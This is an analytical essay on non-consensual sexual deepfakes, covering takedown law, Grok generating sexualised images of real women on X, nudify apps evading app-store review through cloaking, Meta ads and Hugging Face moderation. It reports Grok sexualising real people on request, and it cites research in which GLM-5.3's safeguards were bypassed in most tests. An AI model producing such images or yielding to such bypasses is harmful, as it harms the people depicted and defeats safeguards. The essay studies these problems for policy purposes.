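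Networks can also share fingerprints of images. Adult victims can use StopNCII.org to create a fingerprint on their own device and submit it without sending the picture. Participating companies then compare the fingerprint with what people upload. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for pictures of minors.

Fingerprint matching doesn't work on a new fake, because nobody has fingerprinted it yet. Someone with a nudify tool can make a second fake from the same photo, with a different body or pose, and its fingerprint may be very different from the first one's. The victim has to report each new version, and she can send a fingerprint to StopNCII only if she has a copy of the fake. Fingerprinting the original photo would not help much, since it would mostly match copies of that harmless photo.

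Software that detects nudity can flag a picture nobody has seen before. This is useful on a network that bans nudity, where moderators don't need to ask about consent, but much less useful on X, which allows nudity if it is consensual.

### An audit of X before the law changed

Li and colleagues tested how X handled reports in 2024. They generated nude pictures of five fictional women, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces didn't match real people. They posted each picture ten times, using ten new accounts. They reported half of the 50 posts as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly.

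X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 pictures in the nudity group during the three-week study and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

X dealt with all the copyright reports about each woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only five decisions. Even so, chance would produce such a clean split between two groups of five less than 1% of the time. A bigger worry is that the nudity form required an official ID, and an invented person can't have a real one. X may have considered those reports incomplete, although it never asked for anything more.

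Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy rule. The photographer owns the copyright in a photo, so a victim has a claim only if she took the photo herself. Her claim to a fake that somebody else generated is doubtful. X also passes the complainant's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture, which could be dangerous if he is a stalker or a former partner.

In a preliminary test, X left identical copies of a reported picture online, even when the same account had posted them.

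X has since added an option for reports under the new US law. But Indicator checked only whether platforms had forms, not whether they removed anything, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the audit since the law took effect.

### The Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or realistic fakes. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

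Platforms had another year to set up a removal process, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

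The Act also requires platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". This is narrower than the duty to remove duplicates that Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes. A platform could argue that a cropped or mirrored version isn't identical, and a second fake of the same woman certainly isn't. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Its guide for businesses suggests, but doesn't require, that platforms use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing and share their hashes with other companies.

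The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, as the FTC (2026) reminded platforms on the day enforcement began. If X ignored 25 valid requests today, as it ignored the 25 nudity reports in 2024, and each counted as one violation, it could owe:

25 × $53,088 = $1,327,200

That is a small sum for a large company, but the total would rise quickly if a platform ignored thousands of requests.

### Enforcement so far

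FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson first wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, shortly before the deadline. The following week the FTC warned 12 nudify sites that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no removal process. Requiring a removal process is an odd remedy for such sites, because a victim would have to find out which tool made the picture, and a site could comply by adding a form while continuing to make new fakes.

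The agency also set up a website where people can complain about platforms, and promoted it again that September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). These steps encourage compliance but don't penalise platforms.

The Justice Department has gone further against sites that exist to publish such images, seizing their domains in June, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, describes the first domain seizures under it in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*.

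Threats of punishment may do little to deter committed makers of sexual deepfakes. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people create these images. They published the study in February, before the 48-hour duty began, so it can't show whether that duty reduces how many people see the images.

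### Can people abuse the 48-hour rule?

Jess Miers, a law professor, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the Take It Down Act "a weapon of mass censorship" (*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, 2025). She and several internet rights groups worry that people will use false notices to get lawful material removed.

The incentives favour removal. Suppose a moderator thinks a request has only a 2% chance of being valid. If the FTC punished every mistake, leaving the picture up would have an expected cost of about $1,060 (0.02 × $53,088). Removing it would carry no legal penalty, because the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it later turns out to be lawful. The Act doesn't give the uploader a right to object before or after removal, whereas the DMCA has a counter-notice procedure. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told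 Indicator that the result is a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She fears people will target trans people, sex workers who post consensual content, and political speech the government dislikes.

Supporters can reply that a complainant must sign the request and give contact details, which should discourage some casual abuse. The Act also penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform has a defence if it investigates a doubtful request and gives a sensible reason for refusing it. In its guide, the FTC expects platforms to explain refusals. The good-faith protection applies when the facts make unlawful publication "apparent", which arguably excludes removal without any check.

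These replies are stronger for political speech than for sex workers. A moderator can see at a glance that a clip of a politician's speech contains no nudity and reject the request. But when someone falsely complains about a consensual nude, the picture looks exactly like one the platform has to remove. Letting uploaders appeal and prove consent after removal would help, and networks can offer this without waiting for Congress.

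Pfefferkorn also expects enforcement to be uneven, and expects X to face few consequences because of its closeness to the Trump administration. President Trump added to concerns that the bill would be used politically when he told Congress that he would use it for himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online."

### Shorter deadlines

India's amended IT rules give platforms two hours to remove a nude or sexual fake after a complaint by the person shown or someone acting for them. The previous limit was 24 hours. The British government announced in February 2026 that it would require removal within 48 hours, the same limit as in the United States. Companies that break the British rule would face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

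Most people see a post soon after it appears, so India's two-hour limit could prevent much more of the harm than the American limit of 48 hours. Li and colleagues cite research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours. A network could therefore meet the American deadline, which runs from the victim's report, after most of the audience had already seen the picture. But two hours leaves hardly any time to check a doubtful complaint, and small platforms without night staff would probably have to remove pictures first and check later.

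A network could reduce this conflict by hiding a reported picture immediately and deciding later whether to delete it. False complaints would still hide legitimate pictures for a while, but the uploader could get the picture back.

### Grok and X

Elon Musk's company xAI owned both the Grok chatbot, which could generate images, and the social network X. In December 2025 it added image editing to Grok, which let X users reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to change her clothes. Grok posted the result publicly in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that users could now make and publish a fake with a single request.

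The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some of children. Musk helped popularise the trend. According to Techdirt, he asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect" to the result. After reports that users were making such images of children, he said that people who did so would "suffer consequences".

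On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced technical restrictions to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that month. The European Commission and the British regulator Ofcom opened investigations, and campaigners pressed Apple and Google to remove the apps. The EU later banned nudify tools.

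Grok continued to sexualise real people at users' request after the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after X refused their request for research access to its data. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the images in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as sexualising a real person at a user's request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those with retrievable images. The share is 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person shown.

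This amounts to about 41 confirmed cases a day in the sample alone, which excludes private use of Grok. X or the user may have deleted some of the missing images. If every missing image had sexualised a real person, the share would have been about 5.8%. A single reviewer made the final judgements, and reviewers in an earlier check sometimes disagreed about what counted as intimate.

This study has no data from before the January restrictions, so it can't show how much they helped. The campaign group's figure of 3 million is not a suitable baseline, because the group counted sexualised images in general, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one.

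Four-fifths of the people targeted appeared to be women. The researchers' model classed 22.7% as private individuals, but this figure is very rough because the model identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

Nine of the 839 users involved accounted for 20.3% of the cases, roughly 310 in total, or almost one each per day. X could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases by suspending those nine accounts early, provided the users didn't come back. Because X had restricted the feature to subscribers, returning users would have had to pay again for a new account. They could also have switched to another tool. Applied Social Media Lab (2026) cites a study in which searches for terms such as "nudify" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to at least one such tool within the first 20 results.

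The Take It Down Act would not cover many of these pictures. Its definition of an intimate image, borrowed from a 2022 law, broadly requires exposed genitals, exposed female nipples or a sexual act. The most common requests to Grok were for more revealing clothing (60.4%) and sexualised outfits (54.1%), and many conversations included both. A woman shown in a bikini or a bunny suit in a Grok-generated picture generally has no right under the Act to have it removed within 48 hours.

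X is better placed than most networks to stop sexual images made by Grok before anyone sees them, because it has the original photo, the user's request and the result. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking all three together before Grok posts anything. A filter that checks only text might allow a request to make a dress "transparent red", but one that also checks the photo would block it if a real woman is wearing the dress. X could also stop Grok from editing photos of people that another user posted, and would then not have to judge whether each edit is sexual. This would block some harmless jokes too, and users could get around it by saving a photo and uploading it themselves.

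Courts may have to decide how to divide responsibility between xAI and its users. By July 2026 several people had sued the company over non-consensual images, and police had arrested users for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. xAI had itself sued a user and asked a court to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Techdirt considers the law so broad that it is probably unconstitutional.

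## How app stores screen AI apps, and the case of nudify apps

X can inspect the photo, the request and the result when a user asks Grok to undress a woman. Apple and Google see none of these when someone does the same with an app from their stores. They can only decide which apps to accept, what age rating to show, which apps to promote in search results and ads, and which to remove.

### Rules for developers

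Apple and Google both ban nudify apps. Google prohibits apps that degrade or objectify people, such as "apps that claim to undress ...", even if the developer presents them as pranks. Apple long relied on vaguer language, prohibiting content that is offensive or "just plain creepy", including "overtly sexual or pornographic material". The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026, quotes both policies. The project, a nonprofit that investigates large technology companies, has done most of the research on this subject.

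Apple tightened its rules on 16 October 2026, three days after the project asked it to comment on a new study. Developers must now prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. A new guideline, 2.5.19, covers "bait-and-switch" apps, whose developers show reviewers one function and switch on another after approval. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* that Apple can expel these developers from its developer programme as well as remove their apps. Expulsion is the more serious penalty because a developer who loses only an app can submit another.

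### What a reviewer can see

The model behind a typical AI photo app runs on the developer's server. Reviewers can try out the app, but the developer can later replace the model, add a template or turn off a filter without sending the store a new version.

A developer can get a nudify tool through review without deceiving anyone. A face-swap app puts the face from one photo onto the body in another, and people use it to make jokes about their friends and to make fake nudes. The app can be used for fake nudes unless the developer has added a filter that refuses nude pictures, and the listing doesn't show whether it has one.

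Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested for such filters. They searched both stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps, of which 155 worked and let users supply both pictures. In each of the 155, they tried four swaps of AI-generated faces onto AI-generated nude bodies, using a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin. All four swaps succeeded in 109 apps (70%), while 16 apps blocked some and 30 blocked all. None of the store descriptions mentioned nudifying, so reviewers could not have caught these apps by looking for suspicious wording.

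Reviewers could run the same test. They would need to use photos of several people, because 12 of the 16 inconsistent apps refused to undress the light-skinned woman but undressed at least one of the others. Half of the 16 failed only on people with dark skin. Reviewers would also need to pay for some features, since 61 of the 109 unsafe apps charged for face swaps.

The failure rate was 80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google Play. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because Google already required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule. This is plausible, but Google's rule needs better enforcement if more than half of the tested apps on its store break it. The researchers want stores and lawmakers to require safety filters in all such apps. This seems better than searching for nudify apps by name, because reviewers wouldn't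 have to guess what a developer intends. It would also restrict honest users little, since few people have a good reason to put a face on a nude body.

Testing is much harder when the developer hides what an app does. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation into more than 400 linked apps and web domains, many of which posed as services such as language tutors and workout coaches. One app, Viefur, sold "pet portraits". According to Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics, each newly installed app sent a server the user's language, a unique identifier and information about where the user had come from. The server then determined whether the app showed its innocent version or its explicit one.

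Installing Viefur after clicking a related advertisement on Facebook or Instagram was apparently one trigger for the explicit version. A reviewer who opened the app directly would presumably have seen pet portraits. To catch this, the stores would have to install apps by following the advertisements, as customers do, and repeat the check after approval. China requires stores to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI, but Viefur's developers could have answered yes without revealing the explicit version.

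### How many nudify apps get through

The Tech Transparency Project counted nudify apps in the two stores three times in 2026. For the January study, its researchers searched for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the top results, along with other apps from a list supplied by CNBC. They uploaded AI-generated photos of fictional women and asked the apps to undress them or to swap their faces onto nude bodies. They found 64 different nudify apps, of which 55 were on Google Play, 47 were on Apple's store and 38 were on both.

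The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, used new accounts to search each store for seven terms and tested the first ten results for each term. Of the 46 different apps found on Apple's store, 18 could undress women, as could 20 of the 49 found on Google Play. The third study, the Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), used accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy.

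| | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Terms such as "nudify", plus CNBC's list | 7 terms, first 10 results | 14 terms, first 15 results |
| Nudify apps found | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 18 Apple, 20 Google | 135 across both stores |
| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

The download and revenue figures come from the analytics firm AppMagic and cover everyone who installed one of these apps for any reason. Most of those people may never have used the apps to undress anyone. For example, Reface, a popular face-swap app, has more than 100 million installs on Android alone, which would be over a fifth of April's total. The project lists Reface among the nudify apps but did not test it, because it had no free features. The app's home page offered templates of women in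 bikinis and on Playboy covers. Reface's lawyer said that Google had investigated the app and found that it complied with the rules.

The October searches included broad terms such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which bring up some of the most popular apps in the stores. The table therefore does not show that the problem shrank and then grew sharply.

The number of apps is also debatable. The project counted apps that would put a woman in a bikini but not undress her completely, and it sometimes judged an app by its templates without testing it. But its first two studies tested only free features, so they probably missed some apps that put nudity behind a paywall. The finding that app store review lets many of these apps through still holds, because the face-swap audit used a stricter test and found 109 unsafe apps.

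### Age ratings

Age ratings in both Apple's and Google's stores depend on what developers say about their apps. Google says the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings on Google Play, but the coalition also relies on developers' answers. In January, the video app DreamFace was rated 13 and up on Google Play and 9 and up on Apple's store, although it would turn a photo of a clothed woman into a video of her dancing topless. The April study found 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors.

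For the October study, the researchers set up two accounts on each store and used parental controls to limit one of the two to apps rated suitable for a 13-year-old. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), drawing on a Guardian report, says the restricted accounts still downloaded 24 nudify apps from Apple and 51 from Google. The controls applied the age limit correctly, but the apps' ratings were false, so a parent who checked the rating before approving a download would also be misled.

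### Search and advertising inside the stores

Stores' search suggestions also help people find nudify apps. In the April study, typing "AI NS" into Apple's search box brought up the suggestion "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several nudify apps. (NSFW stands for "not safe for work", a common term for sexual material.) In all, Apple's suggestions led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two.

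Apple and Google also sold advertisements for nudify apps. An advertisement for one was the first result in three of the seven searches on Apple's store. On Google Play, two searches produced a carousel of sponsored apps, including one with a template called "AI remove clothes" that prompted users for "a photo of a real person". Google bans sexually explicit synthetic content in advertisements, and Apple bans "adult-oriented themes". A store has less excuse for running these advertisements than for missing an app in review, because it chooses to take money for the promotion and can check the advertiser first.

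Apple told 9to5Mac (*New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*) that it had blocked many of the search terms before it received the findings, and had since blocked more. By October, both stores blocked "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". Blocking terms is easy and makes nudify apps harder to find by name. But innocent searches from the test accounts still turned up plenty of them, and both stores still showed ads for nudify apps to the supposed 13-year-old.

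### Removal after each report

Both companies acted quickly once they received a list of apps. After the January study, Google removed 31 apps. Apple said it had removed 28, though the researchers counted 27. In each store, that was a little over half of the apps identified. After the April study, Google removed seven and Apple removed 15. Apple also gave the developers of six others 14 days to fix the problem, and found no violation in another seven.

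A report can also help by getting an app fixed instead of removed. When the researchers retested DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart in the spring, all three had stopped making nudes, though they would still put a woman in a bikini. The Polish developer of AI Dress Up, an app with more than 10 million downloads, strengthened its Android filters after the researchers asked it for comment, before they published the first report. It said that the iPhone version needed more work. A warning may work as well as removal for developers like this one, who seem to have been careless, and it lets honest users keep the app.

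In the October study, apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores continued to work on the test phones. Removal therefore stops new downloads, but a pupil who already has the app can keep using it unless the developer also shuts down the server.

The bigger weakness is that the companies repeatedly rely on outsiders to find the apps. Apple says it has rejected and removed many nudify apps on its own initiative, but it gave no number, so it's unclear what share it catches. The stores also have a financial incentive to keep the apps, since they take up to 30% of in-app payments. On the $117 million in the January study, their cut would be at most about $35 million over the apps' lifetime, mostly from apps with other uses. Apple and Google could easily afford to lose this money, but they would also have to pay for better testing.

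San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, is trying to change those incentives. In July 2026 he sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). California law covers those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly help the creation of non-consensual deepfake pornography. Chiu argued in the letters that the companies had known for almost a year that they were processing payments for illegal purchases, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

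The focus on payments is clever because a store can plausibly claim not to know what happens on a developer's server, but it can less easily claim ignorance about an app if it has received a complaint and still collects a share of the app's sales.

### Grok in the app stores

Stores can also put pressure on large developers. In January 2026, while Grok was making sexualised images on X, three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps. Apple threatened to remove Grok, but both apps stayed in both stores. In the Tech Transparency Project's tests for its April study, the Grok app refused to undress women in uploaded photos. Apple's threat may have contributed, but regulators in several countries were investigating at the same time.

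The same study found that another company's app, Uncensored AI – No Filter Chat, could still use Grok to make nudes. The app warned users that xAI might process their pictures, then made a woman in a picture topless on request. Its developer, Masaki Matsushita, replied, "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and tightened the app's settings. Apple can deal with such apps individually, but xAI could protect people from all of them by adding a filter to its service.

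### Websites, Telegram bots and Meta's advertisements

People can also use nudify tools without an app store, through websites or Telegram bots. Indicator reported in July 2025 that 85 nudify websites had a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. On Telegram, users send a bot a photo in a chat and get a fake nude back. In October 2024 WIRED counted at least 50 such bots, which together listed more than 4 million monthly users. Both totals count some people several times, but they suggest that the trade outside the stores is large.

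Many customers of nudify apps come from advertisements on Meta's services. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind a group of nudify services called CrushAI, to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Alexios Mantzarlis had reported in January 2025 that about 90% of the traffic to CrushAI's websites came from those two networks. Meta also promised new technology to detect such advertisements.

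The advertisements continued. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found 11,336 of them between February and early September. Meta eventually removed 85.7%, but removing an advertisement does nothing about the people who have already clicked on it. At least 5,909 of the 11,336, just over half, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have stopped these simply by checking new advertisements against a list of those websites and publishers. It told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around its moderation, which may well be true of the remaining advertisements.

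Some of the advertisements came through Meta's own business partners. *Meta ran 7,600 China-linked AI nudify ads, report says* (The News International, 2026) describes a Tech Transparency Project study of advertisements placed by GatherOne, an authorised Meta agency in Beijing. Katie Paul, who runs the project, accuses Meta of going easy on Chinese resellers because they bring in billions of dollars. In September the project also found more than 300 advertisements for nudify apps that involved minors, according to *Meta Ads Promoted AI Apps That Could 'Nudify' Children* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

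Meta says it banned the operator of the 400-app network in 2025. Apple removed 19 of the network's apps at least ten months later, and only after WIRED's investigation. It isn't clear whether Meta had told Apple about the operator. Companies already share digital fingerprints of intimate images, and sharing the names of banned advertisers would be simpler.

### What store removal can achieve

Researchers don't seem to have measured how many people switch to a website or a bot when a store removes their app. Some rough arithmetic shows why this matters. Of the 24 young makers of fake nudes in Thorn's survey, 70% had downloaded the app from an app store. Suppose that this tiny sample is representative, that the stores remove every nudify app, and that half of the people who would have used one go elsewhere. The number of makers would then fall by 35%:

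0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Removing half of the apps would achieve less than half of this benefit. Someone who can't find one nudify app can install the next one in the search results, which is even easier than switching to a website. Most of the benefit probably comes only when a teenager tries several apps and every one blocks the request. This is another reason to prefer requiring filters in all photo editors over removing a list of apps every few months.

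Even then, the stores would mainly deter people who act on impulse. An app store makes an app look legitimate and takes payment through an account the user already has, while an unfamiliar website may ask for a card number or cryptocurrency. A determined adult will use the website anyway, but a 13-year-old may have no way to pay.

Blocking the advertisements might do more than removing the apps. In Thorn's survey, 71% of the makers had learned of their tools on social media, and some might not have looked for one otherwise. The advertisements also send people to websites, which stay available when Apple and Google remove apps from their stores.

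## What model hubs allow and how they enforce it

Someone setting up a nudify website needs an image model and can often download a suitable one for free from a model hub. Hub operators already prohibit many harmful uses, and they have several options short of deleting a model. How well these measures work depends on how operators word their rules and how consistently they apply them.

### How Hugging Face works and earns money

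Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot start-up and later became the main site where researchers and companies share AI models. Gorwa and Veale report that it hosted over 300,000 models in August 2023. Huang (2026) reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that by September 2026 it had more than 3 million, along with 500,000 datasets and a million applications. More than 18 million people use the site. Uploaders range from Nvidia, which has released over 500 models there, to hobbyists who use pseudonyms.

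Each model has a page with its files, a description, usually a licence, and a tab for public discussion. Uploaders of image and video models can add sample outputs. Visitors can search by name or tag, or browse a list of trending models. Hugging Face forbids users from offering rewards for "likes", presumably because popular models are easier to find.

Downloads from Hugging Face are generally free. The company earns money from extra services, such as running customers' models on its servers or renting out hardware by the hour for hosted demos. A large free collection attracts paying customers, which gives Hugging Face some reason to be permissive, but a reputation for hosting nudify tools could put off paying businesses.

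### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies roughly $150 million a year.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected date, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that this was still the target. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) says the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI.

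Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. He also says Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation, but his announcement doesn't mention moderation. Nvidia sells many of the chips used to run open-weight models, so it may be no keener than Hugging Face to remove popular ones.

A hub's moderation can also look self-interested because of who owns it. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018. Three years later, GitHub removed code that showed how to exploit four flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hacking groups were already exploiting those flaws widely, so GitHub had a safety reason to act. But security researchers normally publish such code once a fix is available, and Gorwa and Veale think GitHub's ties to Microsoft made researchers angrier about the removal. Nvidia would probably face similar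 suspicion if Hugging Face removed a model made by one of its competitors.

### From a warning tag to an account ban

ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes the steps that Hugging Face may take against a model that breaks its rules. The table adds access gates and limits on hosted demos, and lists all the measures roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Control | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
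|---|---|---|
| "Not For All Audiences" tag | People coming across sexual or violent material by accident | Deliberate downloads |
| Access gate | Casual and anonymous downloads | Downloads by people who lie on the form |
| Lower ranking or removal from search | Chance discovery on the site | Downloads by people who have the link |
| Limits on a hosted demo | Misuse by people who can't run a model themselves | Misuse of the same model after downloading it |
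| Removal of the model | New downloads from that page | Use of copies that people already have |
| Account ban | More uploads from that account | Uploads from a new account |

Hugging Face can also ask an uploader to fix the problem. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, flagged a hosted demo because its public gallery contained prohibited material. The owner could get the demo reinstated by cleaning up the gallery or adding safeguards. This approach is sensible for a careless owner, but it would achieve little with someone who built the demo to make such material.

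On Hugging Face, the uploader decides whether to restrict access to a model, and can require visitors to accept a licence and share their contact details with the uploader before downloading. The uploader of an uncensored model may be the person who removed its safeguards and wants as many users as possible. Hugging Face could check access requests itself, but that would cost money and require it to judge strangers' motives.

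Hosted demos should be the easiest thing to control because they run on Hugging Face's own site, but the company has reportedly said that it can't filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked what technical limits prevent this. One difficulty may be that demo owners can run almost any software, so no single filter would work for every demo. But Hugging Face supplies powerful processors to demos that need them, and it could refuse them to image editors that lack a filter.

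### Scanning for malware

Some model files can run code on the computer that opens them, so a criminal can hide a virus in what looks like an ordinary model. OODAloop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository* describes a model falsely labelled as coming from the genetic testing company 23andMe. People downloaded it thousands of times before anyone noticed that it contained code for stealing cloud computing passwords. Hugging Face deleted the model after a warning.

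Hugging Face now works with the security company Protect AI to scan models, and visitors can see the results before downloading, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*. But heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that two models with malicious code passed scanning because their makers had compressed the files in an unusual format.

Scanning protects the person who downloads a model, but not the people that person might harm with it. An uncensored model that will help with an attack can still pass every scan, because its file contains no malicious code. Hugging Face therefore needs separate rules about what models do.

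### Rules written after GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had no such rules in 2022, when Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on 4chan posts. A graduate student tried the hosted demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, joined the public discussion three days after the upload, and his staff eventually blocked the model.

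Hugging Face published a content policy that August. It had clear rules for comments, but for models and datasets it only invited feedback. In June 2023 the company replaced this policy with a single list of restrictions for everything on the site. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) calls consent a core value and promises that staff will intervene in disputes "only when necessary".

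Gorwa and Veale point out that the 2023 list mixed different kinds of test. Some items depended on what developers had designed a model to do, others on the harm people had done with it, and several on what it "promotes", which could mean either. This mixture gives moderators a lot of freedom and makes their decisions hard to predict. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the current version, dated 10 April 2025, adds to that freedom by letting Hugging Face moderate other content as machine learning advances.

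### What the rules cover

**Malicious code.** Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code (ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes both rules). GitHub is more tolerant. After the argument over the Exchange code, it proposed removing tools that support active attacks. Users objected, and the final rule focuses on attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware.

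GitHub therefore continues to host Metasploit, a toolkit that includes exploits for the flaws behind the worldwide WannaCry ransomware attack. Security professionals use it to check whether a system is vulnerable. People who defend uncensored models make a similar argument, but a capable model can help someone write new exploits, whereas software updates gradually make old ones useless.

Hugging Face forbids all sexual content involving minors, as well as sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. After pressure from Australia's regulator, Hugging Face placed a duty on uploaders that covers both child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material.

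In 2023 GitHub's rules prohibited content associated with sexual exploitation or abuse. It had removed copies of the DeepNude app in 2019, but several were still on the site in 2023. It kept a popular face-swapping program whose developers said it was not for "inappropriate content". Civitai, which people use mainly to make pornography, banned models of real people in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

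Model hubs may fail to remove models that their rules clearly prohibit. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face explicitly for making pornographic images of female celebrities.

**Altered safeguards.** Hugging Face has no clear rule on models altered only to stop them refusing requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed the model for attacks.

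Moderators could interpret the ban on generating malicious code to cover any model that writes malware on request. But that would also cover unaltered models such as GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI. If their results are right, interpreting the ban this strictly would remove one of the most capable open-weight models, which defenders also use.

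A better rule might depend on how capable the original model was. A hub could allow uncensored versions of small, old models, which add little to what criminals can already do, and remove or restrict uncensored versions of models that can build working cyberattacks. The hub would need reliable tests to tell the two kinds of model apart. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already publishes some, and in September 2026 it ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

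The Ollama registry has had much less scrutiny. Gorwa and Veale did not include it when they compared hubs' policies in 2023. Its rules may matter nearly as much as Hugging Face's, because so many of the applications 10a Labs found mention it.

### How staff learn of a violation

Hugging Face relies heavily on reports. Reporting a model through the button on its page opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Other users can then add evidence and see how staff respond. This works poorly for a woman who has found a model that makes nude pictures of her, because her complaint could draw more people to the model. Hugging Face also acts on private reports, as it did with the demo gallery, but users can't file one through the button.

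Staff could not test every model thoroughly. Suppose a reviewer costs $100,000 a year, works 1,800 hours and spends an hour on each of the 3 million models:

3,000,000 ÷ 1,800 × $100,000 ≈ $167 million

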